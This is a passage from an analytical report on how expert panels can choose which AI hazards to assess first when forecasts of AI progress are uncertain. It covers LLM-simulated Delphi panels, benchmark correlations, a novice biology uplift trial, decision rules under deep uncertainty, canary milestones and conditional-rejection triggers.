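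Progress also comes in jumps, which a smooth curve doesn't show. In AISI's tests, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. A panel that reviewed its list only when a company announced a new model would have missed this change.

An alternative to fixed expiry dates is to wait for signs that the pace of AI progress has changed. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data and could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. By then, a trend that doubles every 89 days would have risen by another 60% to 100%. Their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. If one check in ten follows a real acceleration and the method catches every one, only about 23% of alarms will be real. An alarm is still a reason to re-examine the discarded hazards, but the lack of one is a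 weak reason to leave them unexamined for long.

### Could language models repeat the screen?

Few agencies could afford to reconvene a panel every three months. Lorenz and Fritz tested a much cheaper substitute, in which language models play the experts in a Delphi study. Each simulated expert is the same model told to imitate a different professional, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy of the model summarises their answers between rounds.

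In the first test, the simulated panels received AI agents' scores on three sets of cybersecurity tasks and had to estimate one score that the researchers had withheld. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while a simple average of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20. The accuracy largely disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, so the panels had been using information about those agents and tests. On one set of tasks, the largest error came where the missing agent was better than all the others, which is the situation a panel faces when it is asked about future AI.

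The second test compared the simulated panels with human ones. In one study, experts had estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with the help of AI at five levels of ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, less than the 16.6 points between the study's two human panels. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates but ranked the levels in the same order.

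A study of ransomware comes closer to measuring driver sensitivity, because its panels estimated how ten quantities would change as AI became more capable. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human panel's for probabilities but could be far from them for counts. The study assumed ten criminal groups without AI. At the highest level of AI capability, the median estimate was 30 groups for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. A screen could therefore keep or discard the same hazard depending on which company's model the organisers had chosen.

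Adding more simulated experts does little to solve this. Before the ransomware experts saw each other's answers, changing an expert's professional background moved the estimate by 2.4 points on average, and changing the model moved it by 4.8. After the discussion, the effect of background fell to 0.5 points, but the effect of the model was still 4.4. Five experts simulated by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and they probably share the model's blind spots.

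The discussion can remove a correct answer. One question about ransom payments had an ambiguous briefing, and four of the five experts based on Claude Opus 4.1 started from a figure that was far too low. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000, but after seeing the summary it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, the estimates were close to the human ones at the lower capability levels. They could do this within minutes, but a human panel would have needed another meeting.

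Using language models instead of human experts saves a lot of time and money. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At the same rate, 100 hazards with one quantity each would cost about $110 to $760. In the earlier example, screening 100 hazards takes 83 expert hours, which would cost about $25,000 at $300 an hour.

At that price, a panel could repeat its screen every month, as long as someone updates the briefing. GPT-5.1's knowledge ended in September 2024, and at the faster pace a capability trend would have doubled about eight times in the two years after that. Updating the briefing can change the model's estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of sea-level rise with newer observations, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that the model responds to evidence, but not whether its new estimates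 are more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer.

The models in these tests did not have to sort a long list of hazards, and they were least reliable about distant futures and open-ended counts. They are therefore better suited to flagging discarded hazards for another review than to deciding which hazards to discard. The organisers could use models from two companies to repeat the screen each month, and send human experts any discarded hazard that either model now rates higher or on which the two disagree widely.

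## How to choose screening criteria when the drivers are uncertain

A panel has to decide which AI hazards to assess first, even though forecasts of AI progress can differ more than twentyfold after two years. It can screen hazards by how sensitive they are to drivers of change, provided the choice does not depend too much on one forecast, or it can use criteria that need no forecast.

The argument for screening AI risks by driver sensitivity has four premises:

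1. The drivers of AI progress will move.
2. Risks differ in how strongly they respond.
3. Experts can judge these differences before a full assessment.
4. The most responsive risks gain the most from early assessment.

Of the four premises, the claim that the drivers will change is the easiest to accept. Researchers disagree about the pace, but hardly anyone expects computing power, algorithms and spending all to stay as they are.

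### Whether AI risks respond differently

The most serious objection to screening risks by their sensitivity to AI progress is that most AI risks rise with general capability. A model that is better at programming is usually better at chemistry, persuasion and planning too. If every risk grows this way, a panel that asks which ones respond to AI progress will keep nearly all of them.

Test scores partly support the objection. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

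A single underlying factor can explain 90% of the variation in scores for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It explains only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which draws on a wider range of tests. The methods differ, but the share seems to fall as the tests become more varied, and a long list of hazards is probably more varied than any of these sets of tests.

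Some of the agreement between tests also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models raises the correlation between any two tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an exception, a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models. Epoch AI also found a weaker second pattern, in which some models do well at carrying out tasks on a computer but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability score, but accept that one model can lead in programming and another in understanding images.

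Scores may rise together for either of two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a company that improves it improves every skill. On the contingent explanation, the skills are separate, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If the contingent explanation is right, a hazard's growth depends on whether companies invest in the skill behind it, and a panel could learn something from where they spend their money.

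Even a perfect correlation would not mean that all risks respond equally. Between birth and adulthood, a person's height and weight rise together, but height roughly triples while weight may increase twentyfold. Two AI hazards can also both rise with general capability, one by a few per cent and the other tenfold.

### A trial with laboratory novices

A higher capability score does not always lead to more harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. All the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells,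 assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. In a later analysis of the pooled tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

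Novices benefited much more when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which people with and without AI scored about the same. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI can affect related tasks in one field very unequally.

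This can happen whenever a harm requires several steps. If a novice has a 50% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 10% chance of then carrying it out, the overall chance is 5%. AI that made every plan perfect but didn't help with the lab work would raise the overall chance to 10%, and further improvements in planning would not raise it any higher.

The trial does not show that the risk is insensitive to AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. According to one analysis it cites, people overstate the need for hands-on knowledge. The review also notes that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan and use tools.

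*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes close to screening AI risks by their sensitivity to a driver, in this case attackers' access to AI. Murray and colleagues could not model every combination of attacker, target and method in detail, so they favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. They also kept only attacks for which they expected AI to have more than a negligible effect on the chance of success, the number of attacks or the targets within reach.

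Nine types of attack passed the screening. When the team modelled them in detail, they estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk from seven. The other two had also been chosen because AI was likely to affect them, but the models did not confirm this at that level of AI capability. Most of the estimates came from a language model, though, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

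This evidence is a strong argument against a yes-or-no test, because nearly every AI hazard would pass it, but a much weaker argument against asking how much harm a specified gain in capability would add.

### Whether experts can judge the response

Before the results of the laboratory trial came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

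| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the results, although they knew the most about the work. But driver sensitivity is the difference between two estimates, and the gap between the virologists' two medians was smaller than the gap for the whole sample. The superforecasters were closest to the results on every measure, though they also expected a clear benefit from AI.

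With only nine successes, the trial is a weak test of the predicted effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 27/12 = 2.25 implied by the forecasts for the whole sample. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may not have been so wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success.

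Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one type of ransomware attack. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, and a screen depends most on the estimates at those higher levels. One expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every capability level. Another apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower.

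Neither study asked experts to rank hazards by how strongly they respond to the drivers, which is all a screen requires. An expert who overestimates every response by the same factor of ten will still put the hazards in the correct order. The premise could therefore still hold, but neither study shows that experts can produce the right order.

Panels can at least ask about sensitivity in a form that has a definite answer. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of the others did. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is a driver sensitivity. The small increase also shows that the forecasters expected the effect to weaken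 between the laboratory and an outbreak, since a fivefold advantage in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

Stating the level as an observable result also avoids a problem with capability scores. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. An expert asked about "ten more points of capability" therefore can't tell how much improvement to imagine, but can imagine one novice in four producing a virus.

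### When early assessment helps most

The risks most sensitive to drivers of change do not always benefit most from early assessment. For example, a new AI tool might make two hazards worse in 18 months. Phone scams would cost an extra $120 million a year, but banks could introduce a good countermeasure within a month. Attacks on water pumps would cost an extra $30 million a year, and replacing the vulnerable controls would take two years.

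If the panel assesses the scams a year from now instead of today, the banks will still be ready in time, so the delay costs nothing. If it assesses the pumps a year later, the new controls arrive after three years instead of two, which costs $30 million, even though the pump risk responds only a quarter as strongly as the scam risk. A strong response is therefore a good reason for early assessment only if preparation takes a long time or the harm is already close.

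### Four rules for two places

Decision researchers speak of deep uncertainty when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which outcomes matter or how outside conditions will change. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares rules for choosing among options in such situations. A panel can adapt several of these rules to decide which hazards to keep.

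The table gives invented figures for four hazards on three paths of AI progress over the next two years. Each figure is the yearly harm that the hazard would add, in hundreds of millions of dollars. The panel can assess two of the hazards.

| Hazard | Slow (probability 0.3) | Trend (0.5) | Fast (0.2) | Expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
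| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Hazard A might be automated fraud, which grows steadily as AI improves. B might be sabotage that becomes possible only when AI can do months of expert work on its own. C is harm from unreliable systems, such as a medical assistant that misreads test results. On the slow and trend paths, clinics adopt such systems faster than companies fix the faults. On the fast path, better systems make so few mistakes that the harm does not grow. D might be a minor form of spam.

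**Highest expected increase.** The panel multiplies each increase by the probability of its path and adds the results. For A this gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9. The panel keeps A and C. This rule works well with reliable probabilities, but few panels have them. If p is the probability of fast progress, B's expected increase is 4p and C's is 2 × (1 − p), so B replaces C when p exceeds one third. A panel could hardly justify choosing 20% over 35% with the evidence available on AI progress.

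If the criterion is **an increase of at least 3 on any path**, the panel keeps A and B. The panel doesn't need probabilities, but it must believe every path on its list deserves attention, because one far-fetched path can make it keep a hazard that almost certainly will not grow.

If the criterion is **an increase of at least 1 on every path**, the panel keeps only A and leaves the second place empty. This suits a panel that wants its work to be useful whatever happens, but it excludes any hazard that depends on a threshold, such as B, however large the harm beyond it.

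**Smallest possible regret.** For each pair of hazards, the panel adds up the increases on each path and subtracts that total from the highest total any pair could reach on the same path. The difference is the pair's regret on that path. The highest totals are 3 on the slow path, 4 on the trend path and 7 on the fast path.

| Pair | Regret, slow | Regret, trend | Regret, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
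| A and B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The panel keeps A and B, whose largest regret is 2. Without the fast path, A and C would have no regret, and the panel would keep them instead. The rule uses no probabilities, but it treats an unlikely path as seriously as a likely one. It also requires figures that the panel can add up, so it does not work with ordinary 1-to-5 scores. For a full list, the calculation needs software, because there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 hazards out of 100.

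A different cautious rule, which compares pairs only by their lowest total, favors A and C again. They never cover less than 3, while A and B cover only 1 on the slow path. This rule protects the panel from spending its time on risks that hardly grow, while the regret rule protects it from missing a large one. McPhail and colleagues trace many disagreements between rules to such different ideas of what makes a choice robust. They report that three approaches gave similar results in a 2007 comparison, but that the rule could significantly affect the choice in one from 2015.

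In this example, all four rules keep A and none keeps D, so a panel can decide on those two without choosing a rule, leaving only B and C in dispute. Unreliable systems cause visible incidents, so the panel might already know a good deal about C, which would be a reason to assess B instead. But if the panel could recognise fast progress early enough to assess B then, it could assess C now.

### Criteria that need no forecast

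Another option is to rank hazards by features that stay roughly the same however fast AI improves. Two of OpenAI's five criteria, that the harm be severe and that it be instantaneous or irremediable, partly rely on such features.

Severity is the simplest of these features. A panel can judge how many people a released pathogen would kill without knowing when AI will be able to help make one. But AI can change the severity of an event. In the models that Murray and colleagues built, AI increased the damage from each successful attack, as well as the number of attacks and their chance of success. A list ranked purely by severity would also put the worker who poisons a town's water by hand near the top, although AI has no effect on that risk, so the panel still needs to check that each risk is linked to AI.

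Irreversibility matters because it limits what a panel can learn from mistakes. If a panel wrongly discards a reversible hazard, such as theft from bank accounts, early incidents will reveal the error while the loss is still small, and the bank can refund the money and change its procedures. If the hazard is the release of a dangerous AI model, the first incident may come too late, because nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Many harms are neither fully reversible nor fully permanent, and experts will disagree about cases such as the loss of a profession's skills.

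Preparation time is a useful criterion because engineers and officials can often estimate it from past projects. Suppose protection against one hazard takes three years to build and protection against another takes three months, and nobody knows when either hazard will arrive. If both arrive in a year, the first protection will be two years late and the second nine months early. If both arrive in four years, both protections will be ready, but the first with only a year to spare. The slower project is more urgent in both cases. This no longer holds if the panel has good reason to think the hazards will arrive at very different times, such as one in two months and the other in ten years.

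A panel can also consider how much a risk could grow. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about AI's effect on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without it. Even perfect AI could raise an 85% chance only to 100%, multiplying the risk by less than 1.2, whereas a step that succeeds 10% of the time could improve tenfold. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains more generally that estimating AI's effect adds little when a value is bound to stay nearly the same. A panel can set this upper limit on sensitivity without any forecast, but a step with room to grow may still not respond to AI at all.

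### Capabilities that unlock others

It may also be possible to find capabilities on which many others depend. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for this and named it after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. It begins with an event of concern, such as AI that can sway elections, and has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones that AI would have to reach before the event could happen.
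2. They draw a graph with arrows between milestones. An arrow from one to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that block the way to something important. These are the canaries.

In one of their two examples, Cremer and Whittlestone suppose that people who run online influence campaigns name chatbots' poor conversation as their main obstacle, because voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a machine. Language experts would then map the skills that a convincing chatbot needs. One of these, such as recognising the emotion in a message, might prove to be a canary, or early warning sign. AI models became fluent in conversation within a few years, so a panel that had watched this obstacle in 2021 would soon have had reason to reassess election manipulation.

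The second example was AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for most economically useful tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, and the two researchers turned the answers into milestones. They identified three possible canaries. One was flexible memory, which they thought would let AI learn continually, learn from changing data and revise old interpretations. The others were a way of representing the separate parts of a scene or sentence, and the ability to reason about things nobody can see, such as intentions. They drew this graph themselves, without a panel, and described it as far from definitive.

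The number of arrows is useful for screening because one assessment can inform several decisions. If six hazards on a list all require AI with flexible memory, the panel can study progress in memory once and apply what it learns to all six. The arrows show dependence, so the panel does not have to predict a date.

However, the count depends on how the experts divide up the milestones. If they split one skill into three, every milestone that leads to it gains two arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone expect such revisions and note that a newly discovered connection could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. They would set a low threshold for calling a milestone a canary, since they consider a missed warning worse than some wasted monitoring. A low threshold makes sense for a warning system, but it makes the method a weaker screen because it removes few hazards.

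The method also relies on capabilities arriving in sequence, with some time between them. In the deep world that Epoch AI describes, one general ability improves all capabilities at once, and a canary might give almost no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary could be very rapid. They also note that someone has to choose the event of concern before the method can start, and that a good map of milestones could help AI developers advance faster.

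A short search found no published critique of the method and no full trial with a panel of experts. An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), presented a first implementation. Cremer and Whittlestone republished the later article in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

### Discarding a hazard on stated conditions

Panels can use conditional rejection, which means removing a hazard from the list but recording the observable level of a driver or capability at which it returns. B, for example, would leave the list with a note that the panel will reconsider it when AI can complete expert tasks of a certain length.

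This resembles robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for planning when nobody can agree on a forecast. Analysts test a proposed plan in many possible futures and look for what the futures where it fails have in common. They then improve the plan or choose a signal for when to change it.

In the example with four hazards, the proposed plan might be to assess A and C. This does as well as possible on the slow and trend paths but covers only 3 of a possible 7 on the fast one, so the panel decides to assess B as well if progress speeds up. If the signal comes when half of B's added harm can still be avoided, the plan covers 3 + 2 = 5 on the fast path. Its largest regret is then 2, the same as for assessing A and B, and it has no regret on the other two paths. If the signal comes so late that only a quarter of B's added harm can be avoided, the largest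 regret rises to 3, and the panel would have done better to assess B from the start.

The hazard must therefore return before it becomes dangerous. If the danger begins at level L* and the capability doubles every D days, a panel that needs T days to respond should set the trigger at:

trigger = L* / 2^(T/D)

Suppose the sabotage would require AI that can complete 400-hour tasks, and the panel and the authorities need 178 days to respond. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 89 days, it will double twice in that time, so the trigger should be 100 hours. If it doubles every 196 days, a trigger of about 213 hours is early enough. A panel that does not know which pace to expect can choose 100 hours. If the slower pace is right, the panel will reconsider the hazard about seven months earlier than necessary, which usually does less harm than reconsidering it too late.

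The panel also needs an indicator that can show this level. METR's tasks take a person at most 30 hours, so its test cannot register a time horizon of 100 hours. Murray and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for tests to link with the risk of cyberattacks. They wanted tests that:

- still left room for better AI to improve
- had credibility among researchers
- resembled real attacks
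- had fixed scoring, so that a score always meant the same thing
- had tasks that could be put in order of difficulty.

Of the 24 cybersecurity tests examined, two were used. One of these, Cybench, may not be useful for long, since the best score rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to more than 50% by late 2025. Neither test covers the manipulation of people, so a panel could not use them to decide when to reconsider phone scams.

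The laboratory trial shows why the choice of indicator matters. A panel that planned to reconsider the danger only after a trial found a statistically significant rise in completed work might have waited too long. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Progress through individual steps was a more responsive measure. The novices with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, although no more of them finished. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared the following February.

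Conditional rejection has one advantage over a direct estimate of sensitivity. Lewis objects to capability scores because their steps are unequal, which makes it hard to say how much better one model is than another. But a trigger only requires the panel to tell when AI has passed a certain point, and an uneven scale can show that.

### Surprises and overcrowded lists

None of these rules protects a panel from futures it did not imagine. A chip shortage, a long pause by the leading companies or a method that suddenly makes one skill much easier to develop could each produce increases that are not in the table. In a test case on lake pollution, *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) found that the choice of scenarios greatly changed how robust each plan appeared but had a fairly small effect on the order of the plans. That is mildly reassuring, but lakes are much better understood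 than AI, and in the example above, whether B or C has the smaller regret depends entirely on the fast path.

Conditional rejection has the same weakness, because a hazard returns only if someone chose the right trigger. The panel can partly correct this by also setting a date for reviewing every discarded hazard. People outside the panel should be able to ask for an earlier review if they see a danger developing that the trigger would miss.

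A panel that tries to allow for surprises may discard almost nothing. Suppose it keeps every hazard that grows strongly in at least one scenario, and each hazard has a 10% chance of doing so in any given scenario, independently of the others. With three scenarios, about 27% of hazards pass, but with 20 scenarios, about 88% do. Fixing the number of hazards that can pass avoids this, because the panel then has to compare them with one another.

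Triggers can cause the same overcrowding later. If AI capabilities rise together, many discarded hazards may reach their triggers within a few months. A panel with money for 30 assessments could then have 70 hazards back on its list, just when fast progress leaves it the least time to choose. It should therefore decide in advance which to assess first. Irreversibility and preparation time are good criteria for that order because the panel can judge them beforehand and they do not depend on how fast AI is advancing.
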